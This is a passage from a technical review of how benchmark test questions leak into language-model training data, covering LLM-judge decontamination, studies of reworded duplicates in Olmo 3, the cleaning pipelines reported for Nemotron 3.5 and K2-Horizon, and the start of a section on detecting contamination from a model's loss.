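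Finally, the test supplied ready-made pairs, so the scores of 0.94 to 0.995 measure only the judge. The recall of the whole program is the share of variants that retrieval finds multiplied by the judge's recall. If retrieval finds 80% of the variants and the judge recognises 89% of those, the program finds 71%.

### What the search found in real training data

Yang and colleagues ran their program on several public datasets. The percentages are shares of the benchmark's questions that had a match.

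| Training data | Benchmark | Questions with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack, public source code (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data, source code (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca, 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama, web text and code (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
| MathInstruct, maths examples | MATH test | 769 | 15.4% |
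| MATH's own training set | MATH test | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN, one part | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |

Some of these matches are true rewrites. The MATH test set contains the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and the MATH training set has "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The two questions have no three consecutive words in common.

Others are plain copies. Yang and colleagues' example from The Stack repeats the whole task description and the solution, with a few added labels. Their four examples from MathInstruct are MATH test questions copied in full, followed by a request to write a program. Any overlap check would have caught these, so the 18.9% and 15.4% don't measure how much such checks miss. The source code sample is better evidence of what they miss, because its 26 matches remained after StarCoder's developers had removed files containing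 HumanEval's descriptions or solutions, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues note in a blog post.

Many matches are also weak evidence that the training item was derived from the benchmark. One HumanEval task asks for a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca contains the same exercise. Another asks for the Fibonacci numbers, which appear in many programming courses. An MMLU question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich matches a FLAN question about the same sandwich. The people or models who wrote the training items may never have seen the benchmark, though this matters little to a developer removing leaked questions.

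Synthetic data is especially risky because a model that writes new exercises can reproduce a test question by accident. *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA had a model write new maths problems similar to those in the training sets of MATH and GSM8K. The team ran Yang and colleagues' program on the results, then inspected them by hand. This cut the question-solution pairs derived from MATH from 9.9 million to 8.9 million, a much larger reduction than in the searches above, though each removed question could account for many pairs.

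### Problems that differ only in their numbers

Yang and colleagues left one kind of variant undecided. A GSM8K test problem says that Emil is 19 and that, on turning 24, Emil will be half as old as Emil's father and twice as old as Emil's brother. It asks for the sum of the father's and brother's ages now. A GSM8K training problem asks the same about Diane, who is 16, with the comparison made when Diane turns 30. If the person is a years old now and the comparison is made at age b, the answer to both is:

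2b + b/2 − 2(b − a) = 2a + b/2

That gives 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. A model that had memorised "47" instead of learning the steps would get Emil's problem wrong. Yang and colleagues suspect that models trained on such pairs memorise solutions and do badly on unfamiliar patterns, but they didn't test this. They called on other researchers to debate whether training on them counts as contamination.

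Researchers have since changed the numbers in test questions to see whether models rely on memory. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark, contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with new names and numbers. The paper introducing it tested 25 models, found lower scores on the new versions, and concluded that the models did not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models, using an analysis that did not treat the 50 versions of a question as independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and this explained four of the eight changes.

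This suggests that most of these models had not simply memorised the answers to GSM8K. It doesn't show whether practice on number-only variants inflates a score, because a model that has learned the steps for one type of problem will do well on every version of it. Such practice is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to measure skill at familiar types of school problems, but the score is misleading if developers present it as evidence of general reasoning.

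The developer has to make this choice before running the search, because they have to tell the judge what to look for. Yang and colleagues' judge looks for rewrites, and Emil's problem is not strictly a rewrite of Diane's. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more recent NVIDIA judge that has a separate category for "method leakage" and counts it as contamination.

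## Reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data

Yang and colleagues searched samples of public datasets, and their training experiments used far more leaked questions than a real corpus would contain. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to address both limitations using Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data.

They needed open data so that they could search the text the model had trained on and fine-tune the model on variants of test questions that were not already in its training data. With a closed model, earlier exposure to the same questions might explain part of any change in the score.

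Olmo 3's developers pretrained it on a mixture of about 6 trillion tokens, then on a smaller, higher-quality mixture in a stage they call midtraining. Post-training used three datasets, one of 2 million example exchanges, one of 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and one of 169,000 reinforcement learning tasks, which reward the model for good answers. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all the post-training data and 1% of the rest, sampled so that each kind of source kept its share. Embedding this text, about 260 GB, took two days on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Less than 5 GB of it was post-training data, so embedding the whole corpus at that speed would take more than six months.

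They compared the data with four benchmarks:

- MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners
- CodeForces, 468 problems from programming contests
- ZebraLogic, 1,000 logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid
- MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each

### How many problems had a duplicate

For MBPP and CodeForces, the team took the 0.1% of texts in each dataset with the highest cosine similarity to a benchmark problem, then picked either the closest 100 or a random 100 of them. Language models judged the pairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled examples, which the team also used to train two smaller classifier models. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs marked as duplicates.

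A training item counted as a match if it posed the benchmark problem in any wording, or posed a harder problem whose solution would also solve the benchmark problem. Items whose solutions covered only part of the benchmark problem did not count.

| Benchmark | Problems whose closest match was a duplicate | Problems with a duplicate among the 100 closest matches |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 90% | 100% |
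| CodeForces | 28.4% | 75.9% |

The CodeForces row shows how much a search can miss by sending only the nearest neighbour to the judge, as Yang and colleagues did when they checked MMLU. These counts also leave out any matches in the other 99% of the pretraining data.

Pairs with higher cosine similarity were more likely to be duplicates, but similarity alone was a poor test. Among 128,408 judged pairs, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. Deleting everything above 0.8 would therefore remove many items that weren't duplicates and leave all the duplicates that scored lower.

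For MuSR, the best matches scored only about 0.40, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates when they read them. In the reinforcement learning data, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, and of 70% or more of those with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they attribute the rise to these copies. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the score had already risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies.

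### What the usual filters would have removed

Olmo 3's developers had cleaned part of the data themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), their report on the model, describes a program that checked runs of tokens at regular intervals in each document. When a run matched a benchmark, the program counted the matching runs on either side and removed the document if there were enough. This caught entire validation and test sets, including some with template text inserted between the copied fields. The developers focused on midtraining because models memorise most strongly near the end of pretraining. That focus may explain why the ZebraLogic copies survived in the later data.

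Spiesberger and colleagues also compiled the methods that leading developers had disclosed.

| Model | Disclosed method for removing test questions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | exact matches, matching substrings, shared runs of 20 |
| GPT-3, Qwen, Qwen 2.5-Math, Olmo 3 | shared runs of 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | shared runs of 10 |
| GPT-4 | matching substrings |
| Llama 3 | exact matches |
| Gemini 2.5 | shared runs, plus a check of meaning with no details |

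No single published method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs the judges confirmed. Together, the methods removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. A language model sorted 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs into seven types by how the two items in each pair were related, which helps explain the low removal rates.

| Relation of the training item to the benchmark problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
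|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite question, solved by the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that includes the benchmark's | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

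The last type is the largest in both columns, and its pairs need not share any wording. But word matching also missed easier cases. The 15.3% in the first row is about 176 pairs, and all the filters together removed about 125, so at least 50 nearly word-for-word copies got through.

### How far to trust the judge

To test the judge, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand and had Gemini label each of them ten times. Agreement was good, with a Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP. Gemini's most common serious mistake was missing duplicates. When the benchmark problem was a special case of the training item, Gemini rejected the pair 30.4% of the time for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs and none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs.

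Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the true prevalence is higher than they report. That is probably right for the number of duplicate pairs, but less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because one false match is enough for a problem to be counted. The smaller classifier for CodeForces accepted 3 of the 384 pairs (about 0.8%) that Gemini had labelled as non-duplicates. At that rate, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate has a 54% chance of at least one false match. The recheck with Gemini 3 Pro should remove many of these, though its prompt used a looser criterion, shared algorithmic insight.

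The closest-match figures are less prone to this kind of error because they use only one candidate per problem. The distinction hardly matters for MBPP, where the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of the exercises. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of the problems. This is a safer measure of what the search found, although it is a poor estimate of how many duplicates the corpus holds.

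### Training on half of a benchmark

The team next fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. If the model had merely memorised answers, its score should rise only on the half it had seen. As a control, the team also tested each model on a different benchmark in a related field. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training items.

The team made variants of the mysteries from the logic trees that MuSR's creators had used to generate them. A program wrote a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing one or all of the branches that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, the team paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or substituted new categories, such as shapes for colours. For MBPP, it used new descriptions and different Python solutions.

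| Benchmark (control) | Training items | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (True Detective) | none | 66.0 overall | | 28.3 |
| | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | new story, same tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| | all irrelevant branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | similar texts, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 overall | | 25.1–26.7 |
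| ZebraLogic (ARC Challenge) | none | 36.9 overall | | 50.1 |
| | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| | shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| | all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | similar texts, not duplicates | 22.9 overall | | not tested |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | none | 46.4 overall | | 55.3 |
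| | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | similar texts, not duplicates | 48.8 overall | | 53.1 |

Scores on MuSR rose by about 20 points, as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones. Memorised answers can't explain the gains on unseen mysteries. The model more likely learned how these mysteries work, since a program built all of them from the same kinds of clue, such as means, motive and opportunity. Scores on True Detective, another set of mysteries, barely moved, so whatever the model learned did not carry over. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model gets better at problems built the same way but not at the broader skill.

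The other benchmarks fit this description less well. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help, and combining all three changes made the model worse. On MBPP, exact copies helped almost only on the seen half, while reworded exercises helped on both halves and raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. That looks more like the effect of ordinary programming practice than of a leak. The team suggests that its reworded solutions were varied enough to force the model to generalise. The MBPP results are noisy, and scores on the two halves differed by about 6 points even when there was no reason for a difference.

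Training on similar texts that were not duplicates had little effect on the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score. This suggests that the gains come from equivalent problems rather than similar topics. But the test is weak for MuSR, because nothing in the data had a similarity score much above 0.40 with the mysteries.

### A run at the estimated natural rate

Spiesberger and colleagues then tried to imitate a realistic leak. For MBPP, about 40% of the texts sampled from the top 0.1% had been duplicates, a rate of about 4 in 10,000. They applied this rate to MuSR because its problems were absent from Olmo 3's data.

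They made four reworded versions of each of 125 mysteries and used these 500 items to replace 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples. Other models trained on the ordinary examples alone, or on a mixture that included exact copies of the mysteries. The table gives scores after ten passes through the data, averaged over 20 attempts at each question. Guessing would score about 50%, because each mystery has two suspects.

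| Model | Half of MuSR | Before (%) | Ordinary data (%) | With reworded items (%) | With exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

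Compared with ordinary data, reworded items added 13 to 17 points on the seen half and 10 to 11 on the unseen half, all statistically significant differences. Exact copies gave Olmo 3 no gain on unseen mysteries, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that improvements from copied test questions came from superficial memorisation. In both Qwen models, though, exact copies helped on the unseen half about as much as rewording did.

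The gains depended on how long the model trained. After five passes, Olmo 3 scored 58.1% on the seen half when its training data included reworded items and 56.3% when it didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. By the tenth pass, the model given reworded items had trained on versions of each seen mystery 40 times.

It is also doubtful that duplicates naturally occur at this rate. Duplicates of each problem made up 4 in 10,000 training items, so duplicates of all 125 problems made up 5% of the data. The paper's appendix says that the team searched roughly 350 million texts and found between tens and one hundred duplicates of each MBPP exercise, and only a few of each CodeForces problem. A rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean 140,000 duplicates per exercise, more than a thousand times as many as the team found. The judges read only a small fraction of the texts, so their count is a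 minimum. The higher rate may be right for post-training data that is full of programming exercises, but it is probably far too high for most of a web corpus or for harder problems.

### Is a reinvented exercise contamination?

MBPP problem 297 is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The search found training items that do the same thing, and the judges counted them as duplicates. Thousands of programming students must have written this function without seeing MBPP, so it seems odd to call their work leaked test data.

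MBPP dates from 2021 and includes an exercise on reversing the vowels in a word. The matching training item is a Java file that, according to its header, a programmer created in 2018. If that date is right, the file did not come from the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues don't claim that the matching training items were derived from test questions. *soft contamination*, a web version of their paper, says that duplicates "can result from independent reinvention". Their definition depends on what an item could teach a model, not on how anyone made it. The final prompt asked whether the training item provides "significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part of the test problem". The figures of 75.9% and 100% therefore measure equivalence and don't show where the training items came from.

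Researchers disagree about whether text with the same meaning as a test question should count as contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) treats a score as suspect if the model was trained on information close enough in meaning to point to the answer. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) counts a verbatim copy of a question but would probably not count text that is only similar in meaning. A model can't answer factual questions unless the facts appear in its training data, so deleting every statement of a fact would remove the knowledge the test is supposed to measure.

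The disagreement is mostly about what the benchmark is for, as it is with test questions that differ only in their numbers. Spiesberger and colleagues want to know whether a model can solve problems unlike any in its training data, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who wrote the practice problems. They accept that developers may reasonably aim to cover all common tasks in training, but want developers to say so, because a model that succeeds on covered tasks may not succeed on new ones.

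The 100% for MBPP is unsurprising because a model that has read a lot of code will have seen solutions to beginners' exercises. No cleaning could prevent that without deleting much of what makes the code useful. The CodeForces result is more troubling because contest organisers try to write new problems, and a model that has seen the same problem reworded no longer has to do the hard work of finding a solution.

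### Using these matches to trace a source

A functional duplicate of a training item is only a candidate for its source. Details that the two share but the task does not require are better evidence.

In one CodeForces problem, Tina shrinks a square grid of zeros and ones. The matching training item is worded differently, but it still has Tina, a grid of at most 1,000 rows, and up to 100 cases for the program to handle. Two independent writers would be unlikely to choose the same name and limits, so the training item almost certainly derives from the contest problem. The benchmark's compilers took the problem from the same contest, so the training item and the benchmark item may derive separately from the same source record.

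Another pair is much harder to judge. The benchmark problem is to count the pairs of positions in a list whose product divides the product of the numbers stored there. The training item is the same task, but the list belongs to a character named Chef, the limits are different, and the range of permitted numbers is wider. Somebody may have adapted one problem from the other, or two people may have had the same idea.

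In short programs, shared peculiarities can also be misleading evidence of copying. MBPP's function for the volume of a sphere multiplies by (4/3), and so does the matching function in the training data, which is written in C. Integer division in C makes 4/3 equal 1, so that function returns a volume a quarter too small. This error isn't evidence of copying, because any beginner who typed the textbook formula into C would make it.

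The seven types of match help narrow the list, but they don't settle which pairs are real variants. Near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations are the most natural places to look for variants, and they make up about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. However, some of the paraphrases will have been written independently, and some real variants will be among the pairs that share only an algorithm. The team made its own rewritten mysteries as variants, yet each has a new story.

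### What the duplicates do to scores

A benchmark score can be misleading even if nobody copied anything, but duplicates alone don't show that it is. Their effect depends on where in training they occur. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that a model can forget test questions it saw 144 times if its training data exceeds five times the Chinchilla rule's recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that threshold is 700 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining mixture is more than eight times larger. Duplicates scattered through the early web text may therefore have had little effect on the scores, while those in post-training data come too late for much forgetting.

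Olmo 3's developers measured the effect of exact leaks by repeating midtraining with and without the documents that their program had flagged. Cleaning substantially lowered the scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading tests, and on Minerva, a maths test. On a set of programming problems from LeetCode, the model scored near zero either way. On GSM8K, which had leaked in full, the cleaned model did better. The developers cite another team's explanation that the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. The cleaning also removed legitimate training examples, including more than 60,000 from DROP, and their loss may explain part of the lower scores.

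Developers with open training data could test whether duplicates inflate scores by reporting separate results for problems with and without a known duplicate. On CodeForces, about 113 of the 468 problems had no duplicate among their closest matches. The comparison would have to control for difficulty, because easier problems were more likely to have duplicates and a model would do better on them anyway.

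## How Nemotron 3.5 and K2-Horizon were cleaned in 2026

Most of the cleaning methods that Spiesberger and colleagues compiled look only for matching text. Two reports from late 2026 describe different approaches. NVIDIA searched the post-training data of its Nemotron 3.5 models by wording and by meaning, and had a strong language model judge the results. The K2 Team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, searched a corpus of 22 trillion tokens by wording alone.

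### NVIDIA's four steps

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives two reasons for searching the training data for leaked benchmark questions. Leaks inflate scores, and they can lead NVIDIA to keep a worse version of a model, because it also uses the benchmarks to choose between versions. NVIDIA's pipeline compared about 23 million training samples with 30 benchmarks.

A program normalises each sample by reducing it to its problem statement and stripping template text that recurs across the dataset. Otherwise, unrelated tasks with the same opening instructions would match.

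**Candidate retrieval.** The program compares each sample with every benchmark question by verbatim and semantic overlap. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word runs that appear in the sample. Like containment, it can find a question inside a much longer text. To measure semantic overlap, the program cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes (about 80 English words), embeds each window, and takes the highest cosine similarity between a window from one text and a window from the other. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the best combined score, plus the top two on each measure. It sends a shortlisted pair to the judge only if the semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or the verbatim overlap is at least 0.5.

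In the verification step, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the sample would give a model an unfair advantage on the question and picks one of six labels.

| Label | How the sample relates to the benchmark question | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | same text, at most with minor edits | yes |
| Paraphrase | same specific problem in other words | yes |
| Answer leakage | solving it also yields the benchmark's answer | yes |
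| Method leakage | same method, different details or numbers | yes |
| Style overlap | same topic or format only | no |
| No contamination | unrelated | no |

The judge also rates each pair's severity from 0 (harmless) to 4 (must go). NVIDIA deletes a sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3. Two problems that differ only in their numbers, like Emil's and Diane's, would probably count as method leakage, but NVIDIA would keep the sample if the judge rated the pair's severity 2.

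### What the test measured

NVIDIA tested the method on variants it made itself. It altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It used 13 kinds of alteration at up to four strengths, which produced 49 variants of each question and 14,063 in all. It also added 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields to serve as distractors.

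On its own, the judge identified 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench variants and 79.1% of the GPQA variants, and flagged one distractor. Verbatim overlap alone found about a quarter of the variants and semantic overlap alone about half, at thresholds that flagged no distractors.

The whole pipeline may find far fewer variants than the judge alone. NVIDIA removes a sample only if retrieval shortlists it and the judge then flags it, so the pipeline's recall on these variants can't exceed the judge's. The shortlist holds at most 24 samples per question, so in a single run on this test set the judge would have seen only about half of the 49 variants. NVIDIA notes that candidate selection limits the pipeline's recall.

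The results by kind of alteration also use a looser standard than the pipeline. They count a variant as found if any one of the three signals (verbatim overlap, semantic overlap or the judge) matched it to its own source question.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Upper and lower case switched | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Buried among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
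| Nearby words reordered | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrased by a model | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translated by a model | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Extra spaces inserted | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| Cut to its beginning | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| Random character errors | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Cut to its middle | 82.6 | 63.1 |
| Cut to its end | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| Made more general by a model | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

These results average about 89% and 82% over all the variants. Word overlap and embeddings therefore added only about two percentage points to what the judge found.

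Many of the misses are excusable because NVIDIA counted every altered text as a variant, even when too little of the question remained for anyone to identify it. The 79.4% for translated GPQA questions is more worrying, because a translation should keep all the content.

One false match in 12,763 is much stronger evidence of precision than the 2023 test of the LLM decontaminator, which used 100 unrelated pairs at a time. But a question's closest neighbours among 23 million samples are probably harder to judge than questions from another benchmark.

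### What NVIDIA removed

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions (6.0%) in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accounted for 1,254 of these. About a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a selection from the MATH test, had a match. The other eight benchmarks had no matches, and most of them were recent tests of agents or expert knowledge.

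The judge flagged about 3% of the pairs it checked, so it must have checked roughly 690,000 or more. Without retrieval, it would have had to check about 690 billion.

Some of the removed samples show why word matching is not enough. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and some of these required calculating a new quantity from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Other samples included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, as one step of a longer problem. Terminal-Bench tasks appeared almost word for word, but with different file paths and with setup instructions added at the start.

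Prompts from a chat benchmark also turned up in seven other languages. One was a widely shared puzzle about travelling a short distance, with 50 metres in place of 500. That sample may come from the benchmark, or both may come from the puzzle as it circulated online. NVIDIA's judge rates only the unfair advantage, so it doesn't need to determine the sample's origin.

The search covered only problem statements in the post-training data, so it would miss a leak in the worked answers. It would also miss any test questions in the pretraining data of the earlier Nemotron models that both Nemotron 3.5 models started from.

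### K2-Horizon's search for shared runs

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Language models wrote about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main pretraining corpus. The K2 Team scanned all its training data with a modified version of Ai2's *decon*, the open tool that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed to clean Olmo 3's midtraining data. The scan works as follows:

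1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage to read.
2. Build an inverted index, which lists the benchmark items that contain each run of eight tokens, much as the index of a book lists the pages that mention a term.
3. Look up the runs from each training document. When one matches, extend the match token by token to see how far the overlap goes.
4. Score the overlap, giving rare runs more weight than common ones and requiring a closer match for short items.
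5. Delete every document that scores 0.85 or more.

The K2 Team's settings are stricter about what counts as a match than the defaults for the tool's Python version, which are five tokens and a threshold of 0.8 (Ai2, *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*).

The weighting matters because exam questions share stock phrases such as "which of the following statements is". A common formula for the weight of a run that occurs in n of N items is:

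w = ln(N / n)

In an index of 10,000 items, a run that occurs in 500 of them has a weight of about 3.0, and a run that occurs in only one has a weight of 9.2. Suppose a question has 20 runs, of which eight are stock phrases that each occur in 500 items and twelve each occur in only one. A page that shares only the stock phrases matches 40% of the runs but only 18% of the total weight.

The K2 Team says the scan will miss paraphrased or translated benchmark items. A page that copies a question without its answer also scores lower than a copy of the whole item. The results fit this description, since about 172,000 of the 197,149 matches the team removed scored 0.95 or more.

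Those matches came from 88,625 documents, and two collections that the team was still cleaning added another 8,462. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, at most 0.01% of documents matched. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. MMLU's questions came from public study material, so some of the deleted pages may be source records rather than copies.

Missed paraphrases are a bigger problem for this corpus than for ordinary web text because so much of the corpus is rewritten. In one part, a model wrote 1.1 billion documents, each from a question and a set of retrieved pages, usually eight. If one of those pages contained a test question, the new document could restate it in different words. Even so, these documents had the second-highest match rate in the corpus, 0.017%.

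### How far scale explains the choice

An inverted index suits a huge corpus because it holds only the benchmark items, and a program can check the training text in a single pass. Adding benchmarks takes little extra work. The K2 Team scanned for all 208 benchmarks in its registry but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. Looking up runs of text only at regular intervals, as *Olmo 3* describes, saves more work.

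Embedding everything would take far more compute. At the speed Spiesberger and colleagues reached, an eight-GPU machine would need nearly two years to embed 22 trillion tokens, or about 90 terabytes. A developer with a hundred such machines could finish in a week, so the compute required is not prohibitive.

The K2 Team had also already built part of a semantic search. To find pages for its synthetic documents, it embedded 994 million web documents, and one eight-GPU machine answered about 19 queries a second. At that rate, searching for 30,000 benchmark questions would take under half an hour, and a judge could then read the results, as NVIDIA's did. The index covers only about 2% of the corpus, but it supplied the material for the 1.1 billion synthetic documents, so removing a leaked question from the index before the model generated them would have kept it out of those documents too.

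### Other checks in 2026

Matching runs of words or tokens is still the usual check. Four 2026 papers use it: *Tmax*, on training tasks for command-line agents; *L20-Edu-135M*, on a very small model; *FLUX*, on a web corpus; and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, on how pretraining text shapes a model's vocabulary.

| Report | Rule | Share or number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Tmax* | one shared run of 13 tokens | 0% of its own tasks |
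| *L20-Edu-135M* | a shared run of 13, plus at least 60% agreement in word sequence | 23 examples |
| *FLUX* | Ai2's tool, matches above a set score | 243 of about 62 million documents (0.0004%) |
| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | one shared run of 13 words | 0.13% of 630 million rows |

The last two shares differ by a factor of more than 300, although both come from web text. The two checks used different benchmarks, but their matching rules probably account for much of the gap, since a rule that requires only one shared run of text can flag a page that merely quotes the same encyclopedia article as a reading test. The share that a developer removes is therefore a poor measure of how clean the data was.

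*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical models, finds candidate matches by looking for a shared run of eight tokens, then aligns the two texts, which also catches light paraphrases.

Identifiers are also useful because rewording seldom changes them. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite security documents as training data. Before the rewriting, they used catalogue numbers and commit hashes to remove the vulnerability records and code fixes that appear in certain benchmarks. They applied a 13-gram filter only afterwards. Because they removed the source records first, they didn't have to recognise variants of them later.

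Developers who add embedding search tend to reserve it for post-training data, which is much smaller than pretraining data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) combined exact matching, runs of eight and embeddings on such data. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar split at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. They used weighted runs of five for pretraining data, and embeddings with a cutoff of 0.8 for the example exchanges, followed by an LLM judge and human inspection. They did not count similar questions that had been written independently, so they tried to establish whether one question was derived from another as well as whether the two were equivalent.

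The Xpeng team removed the matched questions from the tests, left the training data unchanged, and scored its model again. The model's score fell from 78.6 to 76.9 on GSM8K and rose from 45.0 to 47.3 on MBPP, and its scores on six other benchmarks changed by a point or less. This suggests that the leaks the team found had little effect, but the cleaned tests still contain any variants it missed.

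Translated benchmarks need particular care. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and concluded that contamination missed by standard checks had inflated scores on a translated test. Few teams measure what their detector misses, but *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, tested its overlap detector on artificially altered texts and reports that the detector misses paraphrases.

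### Why these shares look small beside Olmo 3's

Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of every MBPP exercise and about three quarters of the CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data. These are shares of benchmark problems, so the comparable NVIDIA figure is 6.0% of questions, not 0.09% of samples.

The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the remaining gap. NVIDIA's list included neither MBPP, whose exercises programmers constantly reinvent, nor CodeForces. Many of its 30 benchmarks are recent and specialised, so copies have had less time to spread.

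The definitions also differ. The largest group of CodeForces matches in Olmo 3's data shared only an algorithm. NVIDIA's judge would probably label many of these method leakage, and NVIDIA would keep any with a severity below 3. Its similarity cutoff of 0.75 may exclude other matches, since duplicates in Olmo 3's data were common at lower similarities. The two teams used different embedding models, though, so it is hard to say how many pairs the cutoff excluded.

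K2-Horizon allows a closer comparison because its list includes MBPP+, a revised version of MBPP. The scan matched it in only 24 documents. This low count is weak evidence that K2-Horizon's corpus has fewer duplicates than Olmo 3's, because the published filters, which mostly match words, missed nearly all the MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The K2 Team has released the datasets it built, so other researchers could run a semantic search on a sample to settle the question.

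## Looking for leaked test questions without the training data

Most developers of leading models, unlike the K2 Team, publish no training data, so an outsider who doubts a benchmark score can examine only the model.

Outsiders have different levels of access to different models. Some commercial services return only the model's answers, while others also give the probability that the model assigned to each token. If the weights can be downloaded, an outsider can examine the model's internal calculations too. It is very hard to tell whether a model was trained on one particular question, but easier to tell whether it was trained on a whole benchmark, because weak evidence from a thousand questions adds up.

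### Unusually low loss

Training adjusts a language model so that it gives a higher probability to each next token of its training text. The error that remains is called the loss. For a text x of T tokens, it is:

loss(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A text that the model trained on should have a lower loss than a similar text it did not train on. Membership inference uses signs like this to decide whether a text was in the training data.

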